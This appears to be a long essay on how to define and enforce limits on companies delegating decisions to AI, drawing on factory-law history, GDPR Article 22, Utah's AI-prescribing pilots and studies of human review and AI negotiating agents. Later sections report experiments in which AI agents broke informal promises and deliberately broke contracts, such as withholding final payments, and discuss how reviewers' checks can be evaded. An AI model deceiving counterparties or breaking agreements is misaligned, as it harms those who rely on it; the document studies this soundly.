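Some owners asked for regulation because they were tired of being undercut. In 1831 larger manufacturers who were willing to adopt a twelve-hour day wanted to stop smaller neighbors from working longer. Parliament, it seems at their request, required any mill that ran at night to prove that it was not using underage workers. Two years later, a government commission heard the case for inspectors chiefly from manufacturers who wanted other mills to keep the hours they already kept. Owners who obeyed the ten-hour limit complained that they could not compete with mills that used relays of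 workers. Martin finds that approval of the law spread from the late 1840s, especially among large firms. The US Department of Labor's *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance* recounts a similar change in Connecticut, where manufacturers opposed an inspection law in 1887 but later grew accustomed to it.

The limits also proved less costly than owners had feared. The economist Nassau Senior had calculated that a typical mill made its entire net profit in the last hour of the day. He imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital that ran for 23 half-hours a day and produced £115,000 of goods a year, so that each daily half-hour accounted for £5,000 of the annual output. The first twenty half-hours replaced the capital, the next covered wear, and the last two earned the £10,000 profit, so he concluded that shortening the day by an hour would leave no profit. His critics pointed out that a mill making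 less cloth would also buy less cotton. Parliament shortened the day anyway, and the Lancashire mills still led the world sixty years later.

Companies may come to favor limits on AI for the same reasons. A freight company's board that wants to keep making decisions would gladly accept a rule that also bound its rival, and it might lose fewer customers to slower quotes than it had expected. Industry opposition may therefore not be permanent.

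But the owners who asked for limits tended to be those who would lose least from them. A large steam-powered mill could manage on twelve hours more easily than a small one that competed by running all night. Likewise, if one of the freight companies can offer customers only speed, it may gain less from joint restraint than from racing. Support for one rule also did not extend to the next. In 1854 and 1855, when inspectors demanded guards on overhead shafts that were killing and maiming workers, factory owners formed an association to fight them, with dues of one shilling per horsepower. General approval came more than a decade after the inspectors did, so a government that waited for it would have acted much later.

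### The same race between countries

A national law stops a mill in Bolton from undercutting one in Oldham, but it doesn't stop foreign mills from undercutting both. The Treaty of Versailles stated in 1919 that a nation without humane working conditions was an obstacle to others that wanted to improve theirs. That year the new International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted the Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, which limited work to eight hours a day and 48 a week, but only in countries that ratified it.

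Several governments would ratify only if their competitors did. France's ratification would take effect once Germany and Britain had also ratified. Italy required ratification by those two and by France, Belgium and Switzerland. Latvia was waiting for any three of the leading industrial states, and Austria for the leading European ones and its neighbors. In 1925 the British labor minister was still waiting for other governments to answer his letters about a possible meeting (Hansard, 1925). By 1930 nine countries had ratified outright and five conditionally (Hansard, 1930). By 1938 eighteen had ratified outright and four conditionally, but neither Britain nor Germany was on the list (Hansard, 1938), so France's conditional ratification had no effect.

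A conditional promise is a reasonable way for a country to avoid restraining itself alone. If Britain and Germany had made the same promise as France, all three would have been bound at once. But a government that doesn't expect its rivals to join can also make such a promise to look cooperative without having to restrain itself. We can't tell from France's ratification which motive it had.

Many countries shortened the working day without waiting for the treaty. France, Germany, Belgium, Sweden and others had passed eight-hour laws of varying scope soon after the war, as a minister noted in Hansard's *International Labour Conventions*. Foreign competition had evidently not made restraint impossible. But a government could weaken its own law whenever it liked, and Germany did so in 1923. The convention failed to add a commitment that would still bind a government after it changed its mind.

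### Twenty-five years of trying in the United States

American states faced a similar problem, although they had a national government above them. A state that banned child labor risked losing its cotton mills to states that allowed it. In 1916 Congress barred interstate shipments of goods from factories that employed children under fourteen or worked fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds more than eight hours a day. Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill, sued to stop the law. The Supreme Court ruled for him, five to four, in Hammer v. Dagenhart (1918). The majority accepted that states with stricter laws might suffer from unfair competition, but held that the Constitution gave Congress no power to prevent it.

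Congress next tried a 10 percent tax on the profits of companies that used child labor, which the Court struck down in 1922. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it.

In 1933, with prices and wages collapsing, Congress let industries write binding codes of fair competition. Cotton manufacturers drafted the first, which banned workers under sixteen, set a 40-hour week and a minimum wage, and limited most machinery to two 40-hour shifts a week. This supports the view that employers can come to want uniform limits. One of their motives was to raise prices, since running machines for fewer hours reduced the supply of cloth. The Supreme Court struck down the law behind the codes in 1935.

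The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 finally set national rules. It set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, required extra pay after 44 hours a week (falling to 40 within two years) and banned the shipment of goods made with child labor. Workers could sue for unpaid wages and collect double. The act's supporters left out farm workers and many others to get it passed, so at first it covered only about a fifth of the workforce. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act in United States v. Darby (1941), overruling Hammer v. Dagenhart.

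It took 25 years, even though the competing states shared a congress, a currency and a court. A common authority is of little use until it has the legal power to act and is willing to use it.

### Using buyers and border controls

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Bangladesh had building rules, but its government enforced them poorly, and a factory that paid for repairs could lose orders to one that did not. The following month, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 200 brands eventually joined. The Accord required the brands to have their suppliers inspected, to make sure that suppliers could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any supplier that refused to make them. A union could take a brand that broke its promises to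 binding arbitration and then ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award.

The Accord's engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories that employed about two million workers. By 2018 the factories had repaired around 85 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many repairs ran far behind schedule. Unions brought arbitration cases against two brands, and both settled, one for $2.3 million. But the Accord depended on the cooperation of Bangladesh's government, which did not control it. After a long court fight over whether the Accord's inspectors could stay, a council that included factory owners took over the work in Bangladesh in 2020.

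The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 allows labor violations to be punished by restricting access to markets. Under its rapid response labor mechanism, the United States or Canada can act against a single Mexican factory that denies workers the right to organize or bargain. Mexico has ten days after receiving a request to decide whether to investigate, and 45 days to do so. Meanwhile, the importing country can delay final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods. If the problem continues, it can impose tariffs or penalties, and eventually turn away goods from repeat offenders.

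The first American case concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, where officials had halted a vote on the union contract after someone destroyed ballots. Washington requested a review in May 2021. The workers rejected the contract in a new vote that August, elected an independent union the following February and won an 8.5 percent raise by May. The United States had opened more than two dozen cases by the end of 2024, and most ended in a negotiated remedy such as back pay, reinstatement or a new vote. The United States lost the first case to reach an international panel, which ruled in 2024 that it had no jurisdiction over a long-running dispute at a Mexican mine. The rules are also lopsided, because a country can bring a complaint against an American workplace only if US authorities have already issued an order against that workplace.

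Disputes under older labor clauses took much longer. Unions filed a complaint about Guatemala under a regional trade agreement in 2008, and a panel decided the case in 2017. The panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce some court orders protecting workers, but it ruled against the United States, which had brought the case, for not proving a sustained pattern that affected trade.

Statistical studies suggest that labor clauses in trade agreements can change what governments do without helping the people they were written for. In *U.S. Free Trade Agreements and Enforcement of Labor Law in Latin America* (2018), Dewan and Ronconi estimated that signing a trade agreement with the United States increased the number of labor inspectors by about 20 percent and the number of inspections by almost 60 percent, relative to countries that did not sign. This is fairly good evidence that governments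 responded, but more inspections do not necessarily mean better conditions. In *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements* (2023), Abman, Lundberg and colleagues found that child employment fell after trade agreements without a ban on child labor, but not after agreements that included one. One possible reason is that a ban lowers the wages children can earn, so poor families need more of them to work.

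### What a limit on delegation would lack

In all these cases, inspectors could observe something physical, such as a running engine, a locked fire exit or a cracked column. Even so, Britain took twenty years after the first inspectors to set a limit on hours that they could check. Delegation is harder to observe than hours, because a board that approves whatever its software recommends looks much like a board that decides. The software-made shortlist lets a company obey a limit on delegation while defeating its purpose, as relays did with the ten-hour day. Parliament solved its problem by regulating something visible that was closely tied to what it cared about, and accepting a slightly weaker limit in return. A limit on delegation might need a similar compromise, such as a ban on issuing quotes when no one is in the office.

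The factory laws also protected people who had a reason to complain. British mill workers were often too frightened to complain, but they organized and petitioned, and the workers in Silao voted out a contract once someone protected the ballot. When a freight company's board delegates decisions to an AI system, the directors may be both breaking the agreement and losing control, and they are unlikely to report themselves. Their dispatchers might report them, but a dispatcher whose job has gone to an AI system no longer sees how the company makes its decisions.

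Workers also had leverage because their employers needed them, but they had less of it when trade was poor. In 1847, spinners around Ashton went on strike against a pay cut at a time when the mills had little work for them, and within a month they returned on the owners' terms. People whom AI has replaced would be in that position even when trade was good. A limit would therefore be easier to win while companies still depend on the people it protects.

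The freight companies have a government above them, so their race is the easiest kind to stop by law. Where governments are weak, a few large AI suppliers might do what the clothing brands did in Bangladesh and refuse to serve companies that break the limit. But their incentives are worse, because the brands feared being linked to another disaster, while an AI supplier earns more each time a customer hands over another decision. States racing one another have neither a government above them nor a buyer they all depend on. Their closest precedent is the 1919 convention. France offered to be bound by it as soon as Germany and Britain were, but neither ever ratified it.

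## Defining a limit on delegation that can be enforced

Suppose lawyers for the two freight companies first draft the limit as a single sentence, "People, not software, make all major decisions." Both boards could sign it and then ignore it, and no inspector could prove a breach, because the sentence does not specify which decisions are major, what a person must do to make one, what record would prove it, or whether one automated decision breaks the agreement.

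### Choices in the draft

The lawyers could define "major" by money, for example, as every contract above $50,000. An inspector can check that against invoices, but a company can split a $200,000 contract into five of $40,000. Adding up each customer's contracts over a year would prevent this, but it would not cover the thousands of small quotes that software might issue, which together may matter more than any large contract. The lawyers could instead define major decisions by their effect, such as whether a decision seriously affects someone's livelihood. That definition is harder to evade, but the parties can argue about what "seriously" means in every case.

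They also have to choose how much the person does.

| A person must | Advantage | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the case before seeing the software's answer | Keeps human judgment in use | Staff look up the answer first |
| Approve each decision before it takes effect | Can stop a mistake in time | Staff approve everything in seconds |
| Be able to reverse a decision | Costs little speed | Nobody looks until the truck has left |
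| Review a sample afterwards | Cheap, and leaves time for each case | The company picks the sample or ignores the findings |

Records of human review are also a problem, because a signature proves only that somebody clicked. Written reasons were better evidence when writing them took thought, but software can now write them. A log of which documents a reviewer opened, how long they were open, and what she changed is harder to fake, but the company keeps the log, so an outsider needs some way to test it.

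If the rule applies to every decision, one leaked file can prove a breach. But a company that makes 10,000 decisions a month and makes a mistake in one of every thousand will commit ten breaches a month while trying to comply. A rule for the whole organization, such as "people must decide at least half of all contracts by value", tolerates such mistakes, but it is easier to evade. A freight company could satisfy it by having its directors decide the big renewals, which nobody contests, while software decides the new contracts that the two companies compete for.

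### The European rule on automated decisions

The European Union already has a limit of this kind. Article 22 of its data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in.

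The word "solely" is the weak point, because it leaves unclear whether software has decided alone when a bank employee signs off on whatever it recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar question in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

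In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. They reasoned that if only the bank's final act counted, companies could get around Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain its score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concluded that involving bank staff made no difference, since they nearly always followed the score.

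This improves on the word "solely" because it shifts attention from the job title of whoever signs to how often staff follow the software when it recommends a refusal, which an inspector can count. But the court set no threshold, so a bank whose staff overrule one low score in five might escape the rule, and it could arrange those reversals for that purpose. The case was also slow. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018 and the judgment came in December 2023, after which the German court still had to decide whether a national law provided a valid exception.

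Article 22 would do little for the freight boards in any case. It protects individuals from automated decisions about them, while most freight contracts are between companies. It also lets the individual consent to such decisions, which makes sense for a personal right but not for a pact between rivals. Customers who prefer a faster quote would agree to automation.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The member states' first compromise draft appears to have dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed on a negotiating position for the whole Digital Omnibus package in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating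 stance*. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

### Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The scope of this limit is very clear because it covers one rare decision with enormous effects, and everybody knows who is supposed to make it. The promise was probably easy to make because neither government, unlike a freight company, had much to gain by delegating.

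But the presidents did not define control or provide for inspections or penalties. Software could detect an incoming attack, estimate how certain the detection is, and offer the president three responses, and both governments could still say that a human decides. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen. That is enough time to choose one of the three responses, but hardly enough to question how the software arrived at them.

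### Utah's disappearing doctor

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorized its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments, with physician review in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The AI can prescribe only treatments approved in advance and does not handle severe acne.

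The company's own description, in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), differs on some details. According to the company, two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage. In the last stage, physicians review a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a human. To move up a stage, the system must agree with physicians 95 percent of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must consent in writing.

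This is much better drafted than "solely" because it specifies who reviews what and when, and ties each relaxation to a number. But the numbers are still small. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 500 would have about a 37 percent chance of handling 500 patients without an incident.

The agreement target also gives reviewing doctors a reason to agree with the AI if the company pays them, because each objection delays their employer's expansion. Legion's related pilot, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

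A third pilot suggests that doctors do object to an AI's recommendations rather than approve them automatically. Doctronic's AI renews common prescriptions, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals it recommended in the first five months. The sample was small, and the company's own doctors supplied the data. Utah has since begun an independent review.

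In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Officials declined, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. But physicians review every renewal only in the first stage. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that staged plans like these make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

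This is not a defect for Utah, which wants to find out when doctors can safely step back. A limit for the freight companies would have the opposite purpose. If software were allowed to sign contracts once it agreed with the directors 95 percent of the time, the best software would take over soonest, and the directors would lose decisions they wanted to keep.

### How well people check software

Rules that rely on human review assume that reviewers notice mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes flawed software look acceptable and lets agencies blame the reviewers. He proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their reviewers can catch errors before they can use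 the software.

Experiments since then mostly support his doubts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 percent. Experience helps, but a bank or freight company whose staff only approve recommendations will have fewer experienced people each year.

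Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people select job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. Participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at about equal rates when they received no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations strongly favored one group, participants followed them up to 90 percent of the time. Professional recruiters might take more care, since the participants had no career at stake.

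In 2014 Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the clerks had given up questioning the software or it was usually right.

### A bank with 72 seconds per refusal

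Suppose a group of banks agrees to the rule "a human must decide every refusal of credit". At one bank, software recommends 400 refusals a day and a single employee reviews them all. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 72 seconds for each applicant, which is enough to read the software's summary and click. The bank has complied with the rule, but almost no one would think she decided 400 cases.

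The banks could redraft the rule like this:

> A named employee decides every refusal after spending at least ten minutes on the file. Each month the bank reports what share of the software's refusals its employees reversed. The regulator adds invented applications that the software has wrongly refused, and employees must reverse at least eight in ten of those refusals.

At ten minutes each, one reviewer can handle 48 files a day, so the bank now needs nine reviewers. They may still open a file, ignore it for nine minutes and click. The software can record how long a file stays on the screen, but not whether anyone is thinking about it. The stricter rule also makes cheating more rewarding, since a bank that secretly automates its refusals now saves nine salaries instead of one.

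The reversal rate is meant to expose reviewers who never disagree with the software. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 5 percent of the 400 applicants, or 20 people. A lazy team could reverse 20 refusals at random and report a 5 percent reversal rate. On average, it would approve one of the 20 applicants who were wrongly refused and 19 whom the bank should have refused. It could limit the bank's losses by picking the smallest loans. The regulator should therefore treat the rate as a reason to ask questions, not as a target, because banks will reverse enough refusals to meet any minimum it sets.

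The invented applications would expose this team. If the regulator adds ten a day, a team that reverses 5 percent at random will catch one every two days instead of eight a day. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. The test cases may also make reviewers better at finding mistakes. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), found that people searching for an object missed it 7 percent of the time when it appeared in half the images and 30 percent of the time when it appeared in only one in 100. As lending software improves and real mistakes become rarer, reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of them unless somebody adds test cases.

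But an invented applicant has no former landlord and no trace in other databases. A bank could have its software look for such gaps and warn the reviewers, who would then study ten files a day and pass the rest without checking them. AI could help the regulator invent more convincing applicants, but also help the bank spot them. Tests also cover only the mistakes that the regulator thought of.

None of the three clauses defines "refusal". A bank could offer risky applicants a loan at 60 percent interest and record that they turned it down. It could also put a questionnaire on its website that tells people they are unlikely to qualify, so that they never apply. The banks could close both gaps by counting as a refusal everyone who starts the questionnaire and does not get a loan on the advertised terms. That would add thousands of people who changed their minds, and at ten minutes each, the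 rule might take more staff time than the banks think human judgment is worth.

Even so, the redraft is a clear improvement. The original rule let a bank automate its refusals for one salary and still keep perfect records. To do that under the redraft, the bank has to deceive a regulator, which takes planning and people who keep quiet.

### When software chooses the options

The freight board that votes on a software-made shortlist would pass most of these tests. Suppose the software cuts 100 possible contracts to two. The directors could spend a whole day on those two and reject the one the software ranks first half the time, but they would still eliminate only one contract after the software had eliminated 98.

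The SCHUFA judgment suggests a remedy, because the court examined the step that largely determined the bank's decision, not just the formal decision itself. To examine the shortlist, an inspector could draw some of the 98 discarded contracts at random and show them to the directors alongside the winner, without labels. If the directors often preferred a discarded contract, the software would be imposing a choice that was not theirs. If they hardly ever did, the test could not show whether the software was serving them well or whether they had come to judge contracts by the measures it always shows them.

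A stronger rule would require employees to write their own shortlist for a random tenth of decisions before they see the software's. This would show how much the two lists differ, and it would keep some employees able to write a shortlist themselves. The companies might accept the rule because it takes extra time in only a tenth of cases. An employee could still ask a chatbot at home, but if the decisions are regular and similar, an inspector would have a fair chance of noticing that the "human" lists matched the software's suspiciously closely.

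None of this works for a decision that comes up once. A board considers a merger perhaps once a decade, and a president has never had to answer a confirmed nuclear attack, so there is no series of cases to sample. A rule can instead require the software to record the options it discarded, or require a second system from another supplier to propose options of its own. Directors have weeks to review these options, but a president with six minutes to respond does not. A limit on the president's decision would therefore have to apply long before the emergency, when people decide which responses the software may offer.

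## Negotiating through AI agents

Once the freight companies have a workable draft, they may still argue for months over who pays the inspectors, how many contracts the directors must decide themselves, and what the company with the better software should get for not using it. Economists who expect AI agents to make such bargains easier to reach build on an argument by Ronald Coase, which holds only under strict conditions.

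### What the Coase theorem requires

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle trample a neighboring farmer's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will keep an extra animal only if its profit exceeds the damage it does. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay him to give up any animal whose damage exceeds its profit. The herd ends up the same size either way, and the law affects only who pays whom. The Coase theorem generalizes this example. When rights are clear, bargaining costs nothing and deals are enforceable, the parties will choose the outcome worth most to them jointly, no matter who held the right at the start.

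The freight payoffs work the same way. When only one company delegates, it gains 1 and its rival loses 3. If companies are free to delegate, the rival can offer 2 for a promise not to, which leaves both better off. Since each company can threaten to delegate, the payments cancel out and leave a mutual promise not to. If the law instead lets each company veto the other's delegation, a company that wants to delegate must offer at least 3 for something worth 1 to it, so it drops the idea. The boards stay in charge under either rule.

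AI agents could make this bargaining much cheaper. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people do most of the work of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and that software may be able to do it at very low cost. An agent can also run many negotiations at once and start them early. In one of their examples, an agent begins bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027. For each of thirty freight companies to sound out every other would take 435 separate conversations, which software could handle far more easily than lawyers.

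An agent still has to know what its principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a person selling a house, who cares mainly about price and speed, with a buyer, who may care about dozens of features. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which people send AI copies of themselves to look for a partner. When enough characteristics matter, a person does better by meeting two candidates in person than by letting a slightly inaccurate copy search an unlimited number. A director's wish to stay in charge mixes caution, pride and legal worries, so it is probably more like the house buyer's preferences than the seller's.

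Even if bargaining becomes easier, the theorem still requires clear rights and enforceable deals. No freight company has a right to insist that its rivals be run by people. A legislature could create that right, but no legislature has authority over sovereign states. Without a clear right, anyone who can threaten to delegate to AI can demand money for refraining, and new companies may form just to collect it. If nobody can enforce the deal, the rival may pay 2 for a promise that is then broken.

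### Contracts that software carries out

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a game called CT-Bench to test whether contracts help self-interested AI agents cooperate. Two agents start in one corner of a four-by-four board of red and blue squares and try to reach the opposite corner. To step onto a square, an agent must use a chip of that square's color. Apart from two green chips for the corner squares, one agent has only red chips and the other only blue. An agent earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it never arrives. Each agent's instructions are to maximize its own score.

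In the main version, the agents cannot swap chips. They can only promise to use their chips for each other's later steps, and either can refuse when the time comes. The freight companies have the same problem, since whichever one keeps its promise first may get nothing in return.

Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On 20 of them both agents could finish alone, on 20 neither could, and on 40 only one could. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of themselves. Before the first move, the agents had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract, which took one of three forms:

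- A coded trading contract listed the squares each agent would pay for. The game then moved the chips automatically, and an agent that had run out of the chips it owed scored zero.
- A coded points contract made an agent that reached the goal give the other some of its points.
- A natural-language contract consisted of the negotiation itself. A separate AI model read it before each move and judged whether the move was covered.

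| Contract | Joint score, as share of the maximum | Games in which both finished | Informal promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Coded trading | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Coded points | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| Natural language | 75% | 57% | 33% |

The coded trading contract clearly helped, but the agents broke their informal promises almost as often as they did without it. The last column leaves out the steps that the contract covered, which the game enforced. With those steps secure, the agents made 38 percent fewer informal promises, so they had to trust each other less. Contracts matter most when one side has to go first. In a second version of the game, where agents could swap chips on the spot, the same contract raised the joint score only from 81 to 84 percent.

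Contracts also helped some models far more than others. Qwen-3-30B, which broke 94 percent of its informal promises, improved from 52 to 82 percent of the maximum score. LLaMA Maverick already scored 97 percent without a contract, so it had little room to improve.

Natural-language contracts did harm on the game boards where neither agent could finish alone. Both agents finished in 46 percent of games with such a contract, compared with 61 percent with no contract and 79 percent with a coded one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average 2.6 of the 4 that the agents needed from each other. But agents with a natural-language contract made fewer of the extra deals they still needed, and when they turned one down, they nearly always cited the contract. If a freight pact covers most of the problem, both sides' boards could similarly conclude that they have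 no more work to do.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation. They used four social dilemmas, which are games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the freight table.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price and gain by naming a slightly lower one than the other, which drives both to the bottom.
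- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to pay into a pot that benefits all of them.

Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions. Tewolde and colleagues scored the results from 0 percent, where everyone acts selfishly, to 100 percent, where everyone cooperates.

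| Mechanism | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |
| A mediator that moves for those who ask it to | 70% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners, with the partner's record shown | 32% |
| New partners, with their past partners' records as well | 23% |

In the agents' prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. A contract can make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does, by requiring a lone defector to give 2 to its partner. The defector then keeps only 1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating, and the partner gets 2, more than the 1 it would get by also defecting. The agents wrote such contracts themselves, voted on the proposals and then decided whether to accept the winner. One good draft was often enough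 for the whole group.

The mediator would suit the freight boards less well. It ends the dilemma by taking over the players' decisions, so a mediator that set the companies' prices would take away what the boards wanted to protect. Reputation did poorly partly because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with newcomers who had no record. That is a bad sign for an industry where each company meets many different rivals.

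Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. Without any mechanism, the result fell from 7 percent to 2. With contracts, mediation or repeated play, it rose to 99 percent or more. This is some of the best evidence that agreements can end races, because changing the rules made the same competitive pressure reward cooperative models instead of selfish ones. But in this game the payments were automatic, and every player's move was visible.

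### When nobody enforces the contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without an enforcer, using Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent plays a customer and the other a caterer. They agree in ordinary language on dishes, prices, deliveries and payments, then carry out the contract over 11 simulated weeks in which ingredient prices may change and food may spoil.

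The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15 percent of the deals left at least one side worse off than no deal. In one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better. The agents seldom wrote clauses for what should happen if a delivery fell short, even though such clauses are easy to write in ordinary language.

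To study compliance separately, Sajja and colleagues gave each agent ready-made contracts and a partner programmed to keep its side for as long as the agent did. The agents broke their contracts in 16 to 90 percent of these games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. Making the contracts easier to fulfill did not reduce the cheating. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94 percent of the customers' breaches and 56 percent of the suppliers' as deliberate.

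These agents had instructions to maximize their own side's gains, so a customer's agent that kept the last payment was doing its job. Intent alignment does not protect a rival here and may make matters worse, because a loyal agent will look for profitable chances to cheat unless its principal objects, as some would. When Sajja and colleagues told agents not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 3 and 13 percent of games. With both instructions, customers lost most of the extra profit they had made by cheating, and suppliers earned far less than a program that simply kept its contracts.

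The freight boards could give their agents the same instructions, but neither could see what the other had written, so each would have to trust its rival's private prompt. A board might also include an instruction for the inspector to see, then delete it before the final payment was due.

### When one side is stronger

One freight company will probably have better software or a larger share of the market. CT-Bench reproduces this imbalance on the 40 boards where only one agent needs help. In games without contracts, the two agents never both did better on these boards than they could have alone. Both did so in 6 percent of games with coded trading contracts and 10 percent with points contracts. Under the trading contract, the weaker agent's average score rose by 68 percent, while the stronger agent's did not change significantly. A company that expects to win the race will want a clearer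 benefit for itself before it signs a contract.

Letting AI agents see more about each other shifted the terms toward the stronger side. Wyse and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents negotiate with and without seeing each other's chips, position and best route. On the unequal boards, the stronger agent negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when both could see this information and 5.1 when neither could. Sharing information can prevent the bluffing that makes deals fail, but it also shows the stronger company how badly the weaker one needs a deal.

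Those agents were identical copies in unequal positions, whereas *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied agents of unequal ability. Nine models bargained in buyer-seller pairs over the prices of real cars, electronics and homes. When weak models sold to DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger negotiators, they accepted prices 9.5 percent lower on average than DeepSeek-R1 got from a copy of itself. GPT-3.5 did worst, accepting prices 14 percent lower. Weak buyers overpaid by about 2 percent or less. The sellers' costs were unchanged, so their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage than their prices.

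Some agents also made mistakes that no competent human negotiator would make. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above its buyer's budget in 12 percent of cases. Several models told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. Some kept haggling until they ran out of turns, long after the seller had named its lowest price. Similarly, if a freight company's agent lets slip that it would pay 2 for peace, it will probably end up paying that much.

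These were weak models even for 2025, and blunders should become rarer. Gaps between agents may last longer, because results depend on how one agent compares with the other. In CoopEval, where different models signed contracts with one another, Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning averaged 114 percent of what it would have earned under full cooperation, while GPT-4o averaged 45 percent. (A result can exceed 100 percent because one agent can gain at another's expense.) Newer models differ too. When Sajja and colleagues paired AI caterers with a customer who never paid, Claude Opus 5 lost almost $20 on average before it stopped delivering, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

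Both freight companies could rent the same model, which would remove this source of inequality, but they would then depend on a supplier with its own interests. Shahidi and colleagues warn that an agent provided by a platform may steer its users toward whatever benefits the platform. An AI supplier would benefit if the companies delegated more to its agents.

### Choosing a tough negotiator

Even with identical models, each board decides how hard its agent should push. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), at MIT and elsewhere, tested the effect of such instructions by running a competition. They had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent over a chair, an apartment lease and a job, for about 120,000 negotiations in total.

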